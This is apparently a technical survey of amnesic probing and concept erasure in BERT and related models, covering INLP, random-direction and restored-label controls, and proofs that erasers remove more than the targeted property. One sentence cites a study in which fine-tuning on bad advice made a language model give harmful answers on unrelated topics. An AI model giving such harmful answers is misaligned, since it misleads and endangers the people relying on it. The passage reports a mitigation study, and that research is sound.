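To find out where in the network a property matters, Elazar and colleagues removed it from one layer at a time. They fitted INLP on the representations at that layer, applied the projection, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measured how much more this damaged word prediction than removing random directions did. They left out dependency labels and fine-grained part of speech because removing them takes away too much of the representation space.

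When the words were visible, removing coarse part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. Removing named-entity labels also did the most damage there, with a loss of 31 points. For each of the four properties, removal improved prediction at some layers.

When words were hidden, coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. Named-entity labels mattered most at layer 4, the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and the end of a phrase at layer 6. These results give some support to the suggestion that BERT uses phrase boundaries before the top layer, although the loss for phrase starts was small.

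A probe would not have revealed these peaks. With visible words, probes could predict coarse part of speech at every layer with more than 80% accuracy. With hidden words, they could predict it accurately only towards the last layers, even though removing it at layer 3 greatly damaged word prediction. Flat probing curves are also common in newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for inflections such as tense and number. In English, linear probes scored between 90% and 100% at all layers, which doesn't show where a model uses the information.

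### The disagreement over early layers

The peak at layer 11 conflicted with a popular view that BERT works as a pipeline, processing simple grammar first and meaning later. This view came largely from Tenney and colleagues, who probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information. In one test, a probe read a weighted average of all the layers, and the learned weights indicated which layers were most useful. In another, they added layers to the probe's input one at a time and recorded how much each improved the score. Part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

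Elazar and colleagues found the opposite for part of speech in the non-masked setting, where the upper layers mattered far more than the lower ones. Their results for named entities were closer to the pipeline view. Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Tenney and colleagues saw the same general order in the 12-layer version of BERT as in the 24-layer version they mainly used.

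The two findings can both be true. Tenney and colleagues measured where information becomes available to a probe, and they warned that this does not show how the model uses it. BERT might identify a word's part of speech in its first layers but use it only in layers near the end.

Word identity may also account for part of the early result. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) separates what a layer adds about a property from what the word alone reveals. One probe is trained on the word's input vector together with the layer's representation, and another on the input vector with zeros in place of the representation. The second probe's score is then subtracted from the first's. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. The new measure showed that only the information already available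 from the word decays, while what the model works out from context persists much deeper, so the upper layers still contain part-of-speech information that an eraser could remove.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) statistically re-examined the evidence that BERT's layers follow the order of the classical pipeline and called it inconclusive at best. The order of the tasks correlated strongly with one of the two layer measures (0.933) but only weakly with the other (0.319). For all eight tasks, the largest improvement came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the first. However, *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) studied the words that BERT predicts from each layer, without training probes, and replicated the layer order from the probing studies.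 It also found that the relevant layers differ between syntactic categories of words, so a single peak for "part of speech" may be too coarse.

The layer-11 peak is also hard to interpret. When an eraser removes part of speech from an early layer, later layers can partly rebuild it from the visible word and its context. Little damage at layer 3 therefore doesn't mean that BERT doesn't use part of speech there, and damage may peak near the top partly because few layers remain to rebuild what was erased. The peak's location also depends on the eraser. *LEACE* (2023) describes a later run of the experiment on visible words, in which the damage peaked at layer 11 with the LEACE eraser but at layer 6 with INLP.

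Elazar and colleagues urge caution in interpreting any of their results causally, partly because of their layer experiments. After they removed a property from one layer, probes in later layers sometimes predicted it better than before. They take this as a sign that probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the labels, even one that isn't part of the property. INLP removes whatever those probes relied on, but only the linearly readable part, so it removes an approximation of part of speech. Elazar and colleagues add that BERT may not represent part of speech separately from other properties.

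## Random-direction and restored-label controls

Elazar and colleagues used two controls to check whether accuracy fell after INLP because the property was lost. The random-direction control tests whether the drop could come from the general damage that any edit can do, and the restored-label control tests whether it could come from losing correlated properties.

### Removing random directions

For the random-direction control, Elazar and colleagues drew one random vector from a uniform distribution for each direction that INLP had removed. They then projected BERT's representations onto the space perpendicular to these vectors, just as INLP does with its probes' weights. They count a property as passing if INLP does more damage than the random projection.

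The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each kind of removal. Before removal, accuracy was about 94% in the non-masked setting and 57% in the masked one.

| Property | Directions, non-masked | After INLP | After random removal | Directions, masked | After INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 675 | 6.01 | 24.69 |
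| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 240 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 95 | 48.39 | 56.88 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 35 | 56.89 | 57.46 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 52 | 56.19 | 57.27 |

Coarse part of speech clearly passes the random-direction control. Removing 264 random directions, about a third of the space, left non-masked accuracy at 89.65%, so the number of directions removed accounts for only 4 or 5 of the 32 points lost under INLP. The phrase-boundary results are harder to judge because the rule sets no minimum gap and the paper gives one figure per property, with no range across random draws. In the masked setting, INLP lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 points more than random removal did, which counts as a pass under the rule.

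Removing random directions does little harm until many are removed. In the non-masked setting, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.4 points at 133 directions, 4.5 at 264, 38 at 585 and 82 at 738. The control is most useful when few directions are removed and BERT still works.

The effect of removing random directions also varies between kinds of words. In the masked setting, removing 240 of them lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on pronouns, 5.7 on adverbs and 4.0 on nouns, but raised it by 1.2 on determiners. The drop on nouns was almost half the drop under INLP, but random removal accounts for none of the 66 points that determiners lost under INLP.

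The control can also show that a task is fragile under any edit. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of speech models, found that emotion recognition got worse even after random erasure, and so advises caution about any result from targeted erasure on that task.

### When nothing is left to compare

The masked dependency result, a tie at 4.67% between INLP and the random control, fails under the rule, but no other outcome was likely. INLP had removed all information from the representations, and projecting out 820 random vectors does the same because they almost certainly span all 768 dimensions. The test therefore gives no evidence for or against BERT's use of dependency labels.

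Dobrzeniecka and colleagues again got exactly 4.67% both times they removed more than 768 random directions (779 and 900), which confirms that this is the accuracy of an empty representation.

The non-masked dependency result is only slightly more informative. Removing 738 random directions leaves 30 dimensions and an accuracy of 12.31%, less than 8 points above the empty representation. INLP lowered accuracy by 5 points more than random removal did. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, random removal lowered accuracy more than INLP.

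### What the random control matches

The random-direction control removes the same number of directions as INLP, but it doesn't control for how far the edit moves each representation. Simple geometry shows how much these distances can differ.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Let h be a representation and Ph what remains of it after an orthogonal projection. The removed part is perpendicular to Ph, so h·Ph = ‖Ph‖², and

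cos(h, Ph) = ‖Ph‖² / (‖h‖ ‖Ph‖) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

The cosine is therefore the fraction of the vector's length that remains after the projection. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, proves that if a vector is equally likely to point in any direction, removing s of d dimensions takes away s/d of its squared length on average. By symmetry, the same holds for a fixed vector and randomly chosen directions. So removing n random directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional representations should give a cosine of about √(1 − n/768).

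Dobrzeniecka and colleagues averaged the cosine between each original representation and its edited version for INLP and two newer erasers, mean projection (MP) and LEACE. MP removes the differences between class means in one step, and LEACE changes the representations as little as possible. The first table covers the masked setting, and its last column gives the formula's results.

| Eraser and property, masked | Directions | Rank lost | Cosine, eraser | Cosine, random control | Formula |
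|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, dependency | 738 | 425 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| INLP, fine part of speech | 900 | 440 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0 |
| INLP, coarse part of speech | 240 | 210 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MP, dependency | 41 | 33 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MP, fine part of speech | 45 | 37 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MP, coarse part of speech | 12 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LEACE, dependency | 41 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
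| LEACE, fine part of speech | 45 | 34 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| LEACE, coarse part of speech | 12 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The non-masked results follow the same pattern.

| Eraser and property, non-masked | Directions | Rank lost | Cosine, eraser | Cosine, random control | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, dependency | 779 | 629 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0 |
| INLP, fine part of speech | 765 | 617 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
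| INLP, coarse part of speech | 240 | 198 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MP, dependency | 41 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MP, fine part of speech | 45 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MP, coarse part of speech | 12 | −17 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LEACE, dependency | 41 | 31 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| LEACE, fine part of speech | 45 | 34 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LEACE, coarse part of speech | 12 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

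The formula fits to within 0.01 almost everywhere. The negative values come from removing more than 768 directions, which removes the whole space, so they are presumably rounding errors. The other exceptions are LEACE's two part-of-speech rows in the non-masked setting, where removing 45 random directions reportedly changed the representations less than removing 12 did. The two random-direction cosines in those rows look swapped, and so do LEACE's own cosines.

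In the rank column, MP on coarse part of speech appears to raise the rank by 17. An orthogonal projection cannot raise a rank, so noise removal, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues offer as a possible explanation, cannot account for the increase. A more likely cause is that the software ignores dimensions whose variation is tiny compared with the largest. In all six MP rows, the final rank is exactly 768 minus the number of directions removed (for coarse part of speech, 739 + 17 = 768 − 12). The original representations therefore probably filled all 768 dimensions, and the starting ranks of 739 and 760 were slight undercounts.

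An eraser that removes few directions can move representations much further than its random control does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it follows from these tables. For dependency labels in the masked setting, the cosine similarity between the original and erased representations was 0.81 for MP and 0.97 for the control. MP removed about 34% of the squared length, and the control removed about 5%. The control would have to remove roughly 264 random directions instead of 41 to move the representations as far as MP did.

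This mismatch makes the control easier to pass, but it probably doesn't overturn the results for MP. Removing 240 random directions lowered BERT's performance by only 2 to 3 points in the masked setting, while removing dependency labels with MP lowered it by 12.

The other inference is that the control for INLP may be too harsh. INLP nominally removed 738 directions for dependency labels in the masked setting, but the rank fell by only 425, or 433 if the starting rank is corrected. Random vectors are almost never combinations of one another, so the control removed all 738 dimensions. It left a cosine of 0.19, against 0.50 for INLP. A control matched on rank would remove 425 random directions and leave a cosine of about 0.67, which would make it milder than INLP. Matching INLP's cosine would require removing about 576 random directions.

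INLP did less damage than its random control in this case, perhaps partly because its direction count was inflated. This inflation may have been smaller in the original experiments. INLP emptied the masked representations there with 820 nominal directions, so the nominal count cannot have been far above the true one.

### Matching on size, or shuffling the labels

Other models show the same imbalance between learned and random directions. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) measured how much variance lay along a single direction in five sets of representations. Learned directions captured 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random ones averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. Each learned direction captured more than any of the 500 random ones.

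A single random direction is a very weak control. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as removing a random direction typically did. But the paper notes that this baseline measures the number of dimensions, not the concept. In a wider model, the ratio would be larger even if the concept's direction were no better.

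In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) projected a learned subspace out of a language model throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This kept the model from giving harmful answers on unrelated topics, but projecting out a random subspace of equal rank had no effect. Adding the learned subspace to the original model made it give such answers, but adding a random vector of the same length did not.

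Other researchers match their controls to the size of the targeted edit. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a representation into many separate features. Its control adds features in random order until together they remove a vector about as long as the one the targeted edit removes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses random features that were active as often and as strongly as the 26 under test. Removing the 26 lowered the rate at which a model corrected itself from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing matched features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Dobrzeniecka and colleagues matched their controls this way. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also set randomly chosen coordinates to zero and got the same results as for random directions, but this control, too, matches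 only the number removed.

Another option is to shuffle the labels and refit the eraser. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) did this with LEACE. Removing one numerical property of galaxies lowered a probe's redshift score by 0.054 at a late stage of the model, and the eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by 0.011.

For erasers based on class means, shuffling the labels should also match the size of the real erasure better than choosing a random direction. The difference between the means of two shuffled classes is a random combination of the data vectors, so it tends to point where the data vary most. INLP would need a fixed number of rounds for this control, because shuffled labels give the probe no signal to learn and the procedure would otherwise stop immediately.

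Elazar and colleagues tried a related control using Hewitt and Liang's method, which gives every occurrence of a word the same arbitrary tag. Running INLP on these tags did more damage than removing random directions but less than removing the real properties. They rejected the control because a probe can learn the tags only by recognising words, so erasing them also erases word identity, which BERT needs for word prediction.

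One random draw is not enough for any control. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of models trained on two languages, averages over five random subspaces. It also removes only the variation along the chosen directions, leaving the average representation unchanged. A plain projection also shifts the average, which can disturb the rest of the model without removing any information about the property.

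### Giving the labels back

For the restored-label control, Elazar and colleagues gave each label a vector of 32 numbers, initially random. They attached the vector for a word's true label to the word's edited representation, making 800 numbers. BERT's output layer accepts only 768, so they extended its weight matrix with random values. They then trained the label vectors and the output layer while keeping the rest of BERT fixed.

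| Property | Original, non-masked | Labels restored | Original, masked | Labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 94.12 | 73.78 | 56.98 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 94.12 | 92.68 | 56.98 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 94.12 | 97.26 | 56.98 | 66.49 |
| Named entities | 94.00 | 96.06 | 57.71 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 94.00 | 96.96 | 57.71 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 94.00 | 96.93 | 57.71 | 60.80 |

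If restoring the labels does not restore accuracy, INLP must have removed other information as well. This happened with dependency labels, where non-masked accuracy reached only 73.78%. Elazar and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the large number of directions removed.

Recovery is harder to interpret because the original accuracy is too low a target. When Elazar and colleagues added labels to intact representations and retrained, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original, so full recovery in the non-masked setting would be about 97% or 98%. Coarse part of speech reached that range, and the phrase boundaries came very close. Fine part of speech fell about 5 points short, although it looks almost fully restored when compared with the original 94.12%.

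In the masked setting, true labels can help even more, because they supply information that BERT could only guess from context. Restoring coarse part of speech raised accuracy to almost 10 points above its level before the removal. Restoring fine part of speech also raised accuracy above the original, to 59.51%, but Elazar and colleagues describe this recovery as incomplete. That judgement makes sense, because fine-grained labels narrow down the word at least as much as coarse ones do, so on an intact representation they should have brought accuracy to about 66% or more. The 7-point gap suggests that INLP destroyed a good deal besides part of speech.

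The masked dependency figure of 20.46% can serve as another baseline. INLP had left nothing in those representations, so the retrained layer could use only the label. It could apparently guess about a fifth of hidden words from their dependency labels alone, so the rise from 4.67% is not evidence that any of BERT's own information survived.

The accuracy after INLP comes from BERT's original output layer, but the accuracy after restoring the labels comes from a retrained one. The difference between them therefore mixes the effect of the labels with that of retraining. The documentation for *nullspace projection* states that its projection for removing gender from BERT requires fine-tuning the next linear layer. Without fine-tuning, a layer may perform badly on projected representations even when they still contain the information it needs. Retraining the output layer on the edited representations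 without restoring the labels would separate the two effects, but Elazar and colleagues report no such test.

The problem is more severe in the repetition by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who had to remove part of the prediction code to attach labels. With INLP applied to coarse part of speech, that change alone lowered accuracy from 72.95% to 0.49%. The large gains they report from restoring labels therefore mostly reflect the rebuilt output layer, so the final accuracies are a better basis for comparing erasers.

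A model can pass both controls without using the property at all. Suppose the model's task is to report a signal e, which it reads directly, and a property z agrees with e 95% of the time. Each has two equally common values. An eraser aimed at z also removes e, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Removing equally many random directions barely affects e, so the model passes the random-direction control. Restoring the labels for z lets a retrained output layer guess e correctly 95% of the time, so accuracy almost fully recovers and the model passes the restored-label control too. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that the labels may let the model make up for the loss of unrelated properties.

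### Keeping only the property's directions

Controls based on removal can also fail when the eraser removes very little. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* demonstrated this with a task in which models judged whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun phrase replaced. For example, "some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" does not imply "no animals bark". The answer is known to depend on how the two phrases are related (here, animals are the broader category) and on whether the context allows a broader or a narrower replacement.

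Linear probes could detect both properties, and INLP removed them. In the model with the best-documented training for this task, removing either property changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points from its starting value of 79.8%, and removing both raised it by 0.3 points. Even removing the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points in this model, though it lowered accuracy by 16.5 points in another.

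Under the usual rule, these results would mean that the models use neither property. The random-direction control doesn't help interpret them, since removing a few random directions doesn't change accuracy either. According to the study, a more likely explanation is that INLP removed too few directions, because the properties had only two or three labels each, and that the representations hold redundant copies of the information. The models might instead have found some unknown shortcut, but the study describes this as unlikely.

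The study therefore reversed the edit, in a test it calls mnestic probing. If P is the projection that INLP returns, amnesic probing uses Px, while mnestic probing uses (I − P)x, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. The study measured accuracy after every round, as the number of kept directions grew.

Accuracy rose sharply when the kept directions came from probes for the correct answer or for both properties combined, and almost as sharply when they came from probes for the relation between the phrases. It rose only slightly faster with directions from probes for the type of context than with random directions. The keep-only test distinguished between properties that had looked equally irrelevant when their directions were removed.

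A test that keeps only some directions needs many random controls of its own. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's full accuracy and sometimes left it far lower, so a single random draw that happened to do well could make a property look irrelevant. Accuracy also tends to rise as more directions are kept, whatever they contain, so comparisons are meaningful only between subspaces with the same number of directions.

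Even then, the learned and random edits are not matched in size. Learned directions usually account for more of a representation's length than random ones do, so keeping them preserves more of the original vector. A fast rise in accuracy shows that the kept directions are enough for the task. However, they may include correlated properties, and the intact model may use other copies of the same information.

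## How the projection removes more than the property

INLP can damage a model even if the model never used the property. When the probes' directions match the property poorly, INLP needs extra rounds, which remove unrelated directions. If the property is correlated with the model's task, the probes may also rely on features that the model needs for the task, and INLP then removes those features.

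### Surplus directions

An SVM's direction depends on the points near the boundary between the classes, so it usually differs from the direction that connects the two class means. Let m be the difference between the means and w the SVM's direction, scaled to length 1. Projecting out w turns m into m − (m·w)w, which is zero only if m and w lie on the same line, so the means usually still differ after the projection.

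A property is linearly guarded exactly when its covariance with the representation is zero, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters explain in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For a property with two values, zero covariance means that both classes have the same mean representation. If a round of INLP leaves the means different, the next probe can still detect the property, so INLP needs another round.

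*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, the paper that introduced the RLACE eraser, proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary when the probe is a linear regression, which predicts a numerical label as a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. Let the rows of a matrix X be the representations, shifted so that each column averages zero, and let y list the labels. INLP first removes the direction of the best regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. But removing the covariance direction, Xᵀy, is enough to make the representations useless for the regression. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ corrects for correlations among the representation's numbers, which improves the prediction but turns the weights away from the direction that needs to be removed.

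The earlier two-signal example shows the difference. Its representation is h = (z + e, e), where z is the property, e is an unrelated signal, and each is +1 or −1 independently of the other. Averaged over the four points, XᵀX has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy is (1, 0). The inverse of XᵀX has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the best regression weights are (1, −1). INLP removed this direction in the first round, which made the destructive second round necessary. Removing the direction of Xᵀy, (1, 0), would have left (0, e), with z gone and e intact.

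Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that INLP removes the right directions under some other training objectives, so repeating the projection is not a problem in itself. One such objective is partial least squares, which finds the direction of length 1 whose scores have the largest covariance with the label. Under this objective, the best direction for prediction is also the best one to remove.

INLP can remove many more directions than necessary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that a property with k labels needs only k − 1 projections if each removes a difference between class means. For the 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags, 44 directions would therefore be enough, at least on the data used to compute the means. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP removed hundreds more than that.

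### Late rounds and random projections

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested what the surplus rounds do to GloVe vectors. The INLP paper had reported that removing gender seemed to improve the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between these ratings and the vectors' similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. The INLP paper suggested that the original vectors had a large gender component that human similarity ratings do not reflect.

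Most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear probe could barely detect gender any more, which casts doubt on this explanation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore replaced the late rounds with random projections and repeated each variant 500 times. They also tried mean projection, their own erasure method.

| Procedure | SimLex-999 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.373 | |
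| Mean projection | 0.385 | |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 | |

The score after 35 rounds of INLP falls within the intervals for both mixed procedures, so random projections could have had the same effect on this score as the late rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions. That seems right for most of the improvement, since random projections alone produced almost two-thirds of it. Removing gender first may have contributed a little, because the purely random runs scored lower than the mixed ones.

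Haghighatkhah and colleagues weighted these random directions towards those in which the data vary most, so each projection removed more of the vectors than a uniformly random one would. Elazar and colleagues had used uniformly random directions in their control.

A second measure, WEAT, compares how close stereotyped terms are to male and female names, with 0 meaning no bias. In one version of the test, 35 rounds of INLP took the score to −0.310, a bias in the opposite direction. The sharpest change came between rounds 20 and 25, long after the accuracy of linear probes had fallen to chance. In the same version, mean projection followed by random projections gave an average final score near zero. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give WEAT less weight because its results can depend on the small set of words chosen.

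INLP also changed the nearest neighbours of words that had no particular connection to gender. Across 40 randomly chosen words with three nearest neighbours each, it replaced 43 of the 120 neighbours, while mean projection replaced 8.

Losing dimensions happened to improve the similarity scores, but it is more likely to worsen the predictions of BERT's output layer, which was trained on the full space. Part of the drop in performance in an amnesic probing experiment could therefore come from late rounds of projection that remove little or none of the property.

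### How a probe picks up the task

Even a probe that predicts the property perfectly can point in the wrong direction. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from penguins. Cows usually appear on grass, so a probe for grassy backgrounds may rely on features such as a cow's horns. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes information about the animal too.

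It is no surprise that a probe uses the horns if they improve its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it can happen even when they don't. They consider a property with two values and make assumptions that should help the probe:

1. The representation has two separate parts, h = (t, p). The numbers in p depend on the property, and those in t are the features for the task.

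2. A linear probe can predict the property perfectly from p alone.

3. Take the best probe that uses only p, and look at the points closest to its boundary. For these points, t also separates the two values of the property.

Kumar and colleagues' lemma concerns a fixed representation centred on zero and a maximum-margin probe, which, like an SVM, places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. They show that, under these conditions, the probe gives some weight to t.

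The proof starts from the clean probe, which scores each point as u·p, where u is its list of weights. Scale u so that the nearest points score 1 or −1, depending on their class. Now tilt the probe slightly towards the task features, by an angle θ, without changing the length of its weights. The score becomes

cos θ (u·p) + sin θ ‖u‖ (d·t)

where d is a direction of length 1 in the task features that puts the nearest points on the correct sides. For a small angle, the first term shrinks by only about θ²/2, while the second adds an amount proportional to θ. A small enough tilt therefore moves the boundary away from all the nearest points. Points further out may move closer to it, but they have room to spare. The tilted probe has a wider margin than the clean one, so a maximum-margin classifier never settles on the clean one.

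Suppose p and t are single numbers. The points (p, t) = (2, 1) and (6, −1) have the property, and (−2, −1) and (−6, 1) lack it. A probe that uses only p classifies every point correctly, with a margin of 2. A probe along the direction (2, 1) does too, with a larger margin of √5 (about 2.24). The sign of t matches the property for only half of the points, so t has no predictive value over the whole set. It gets weight because its sign matches the property at the two points nearest the boundary.

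### What the projection then does

Kumar and colleagues' theorem describes what happens when INLP projects out such a probe. Write the probe's weights as u for p and v for t, scaled so that together they have length 1. The first round changes the task features to

t′ = t − (u·p + v·t)v

The new task features contain some of p, and by the same calculation the new property features contain some of t. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing. Later rounds cannot reverse it, because a projection sets the whole component along a direction to zero, and further projections cannot restore it.

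In the four-point case, removing the property can change the behavior of a model that never used p. Suppose the model reads only t and answers according to the sign of t. After the first round, its input at (2, 1) has changed from 1 to 0, which has no sign, so the model no longer has a basis for an answer. At (6, −1), its input has changed from −1 to −3.2.

The theorem also covers a probe that puts all its weight on t. INLP would then damage the task features and leave the property untouched, but Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely. Every round that removes a new direction also shortens the representation, so enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

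### Classifiers built not to use the property

To test these predictions, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of the property, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it. For instance, a classifier trained only on sentences without negation words cannot learn to rely on negation. They then froze each classifier and tried to remove the property with INLP. If INLP removed only the property, the classifier's accuracy should not change.

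| Dataset | Task | Property to remove | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60% |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text | Chance |

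The first three classifiers were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, and the fourth used the sum of a text's GloVe vectors. INLP ran for about 20 rounds on each. Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of examples in the probes' training data whose task and property labels agreed. It is 0.5 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

For the three real datasets, the table applies to every correlation level above 0.5. On MultiNLI, the classifier stayed above chance only when the labels were unrelated. On Synthetic-Text, it fell to chance at every correlation level, which suggests that correlation was not the only cause there, although it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

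Training a classifier on a single value of the property does not guarantee that it ignores the property. A classifier that has never seen negation could still react to it. The probe results remove much of this concern. With unrelated labels, the first probe scored about 50% on the real datasets, so it detected no sign of the property in the representations. With correlated labels, its accuracy rose with κ, and it did badly on examples where the two labels disagreed, as one would expect if it was using the task features.

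This also means the usual stopping rule cannot protect the task features. If the task and property labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe that uses only the task features can still predict the property with up to 80% accuracy, so INLP will continue until it has damaged those features.

Some of the loss is unavoidable for any eraser that achieves linear guarding. Suppose the task and property labels are each evenly split and agree on 80% of examples. A linear classifier's task predictions can also be scored as predictions of the property, and after successful removal they can match it at most half the time. At best, all these matches fall where the labels agree, which makes them correct answers, and the classifier is also right on the 20% where the labels disagree, for an accuracy of 70%. In general, the limit is 1.5 − κ, where κ is the share of examples on which the labels agree, and it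 applies to the newer erasers too. Guarding therefore explains part of the fall on MultiNLI, but it forces accuracy down to chance only if the labels always agree.

Stopping early can instead leave the classifier relying on a new feature. On Synthetic-Text with 80% agreement, the classifier's accuracy first dropped in the seventh round. By then, changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although it had not used length before. The theorem predicts this kind of mixing.

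Retraining the classifier's output layer after every round reduced the damage, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the three datasets tested whenever κ was above 0.8. A frozen layer loses more accuracy because the projection also rearranges the information that remains. Holstege and colleagues proved in 2025 that a linear layer retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that remove the same directions, whereas a frozen layer's predictions usually differ.

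### A false positive in the two-signal example

A false positive can occur without correlation. In the two-signal example, z and e are independent. Suppose a model uses only the second number, e, and outputs +1 or −1 to match its sign. The model is always right, and it does not use z.

| z | e | Model's input | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
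| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |

After round 1, the model still gets every answer right, but its input now depends on z. If the model converts its input to a probability with the usual logistic function, the probability of a correct +1 changes from 73% to 82% when z is +1 and to 62% when z is −1. The KL divergence would reflect this change, but accuracy does not. After round 2, the input is always zero, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance. This drop is entirely due to the misaligned first direction, although it looks like strong evidence that the model used z.

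Whether the random-direction control reveals the mistake depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, removing two random directions also leaves nothing. INLP therefore does no more damage than the control, which reveals the mistake. But if the same two numbers were part of a 768-dimensional representation, removing two random directions would take away only about 0.3% of a vector's squared length on average. Accuracy would hardly change, so the control would not reveal the false positive.

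The restored-label control would show that INLP had removed something other than z. Restoring the labels for z gives the retrained output layer no information about e, so its accuracy would stay at 50%.

This control becomes less useful when the property and the task are correlated, as the earlier case with 95% agreement showed. In Kumar and colleagues' setting, where agreement is 80%, a retrained layer could reach 80% accuracy on the task from the restored labels alone.

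The random-direction control would probably not help there either. For a two-valued property, about 20 rounds remove about 20 directions, and 20 random directions would account for less than 3% of the squared length of RoBERTa's 768-dimensional representations. Kumar and colleagues ran neither control. They write that amnesic probing "will falsely conclude" that a model uses a property. Their experiments show this for a test based only on the drop in performance, but the full procedure could still catch some of these errors.

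### Where the theorem applies

The lemma guarantees that the probe gives the task features some weight, but it doesn't determine how much. A tiny weight would cause little mixing in the first round. The evidence that the effect can be severe comes from the experiments.

The third assumption is also demanding, because it requires the task features to separate the property's values at all of the nearest points. In the four-point case, adding (2, −1) to the points with the property and (−2, 1) to those without it breaks this assumption. The maximum-margin probe then uses only p, and one projection removes the property without changing t. Kumar and colleagues prove that the assumption is both necessary and sufficient when p is a single number. We therefore can't tell whether the lemma applies to a dataset just from how often its two labels agree.

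Other assumptions fail for BERT, but this doesn't make INLP safer. Elazar and colleagues' probes did not separate the classes perfectly, and an imperfect probe is even more likely to use correlated features, since they can raise its accuracy. Real representations are also unlikely to keep the property and the task in separate coordinates. In the two-signal example, the first number mixes z and e, and INLP still goes wrong.

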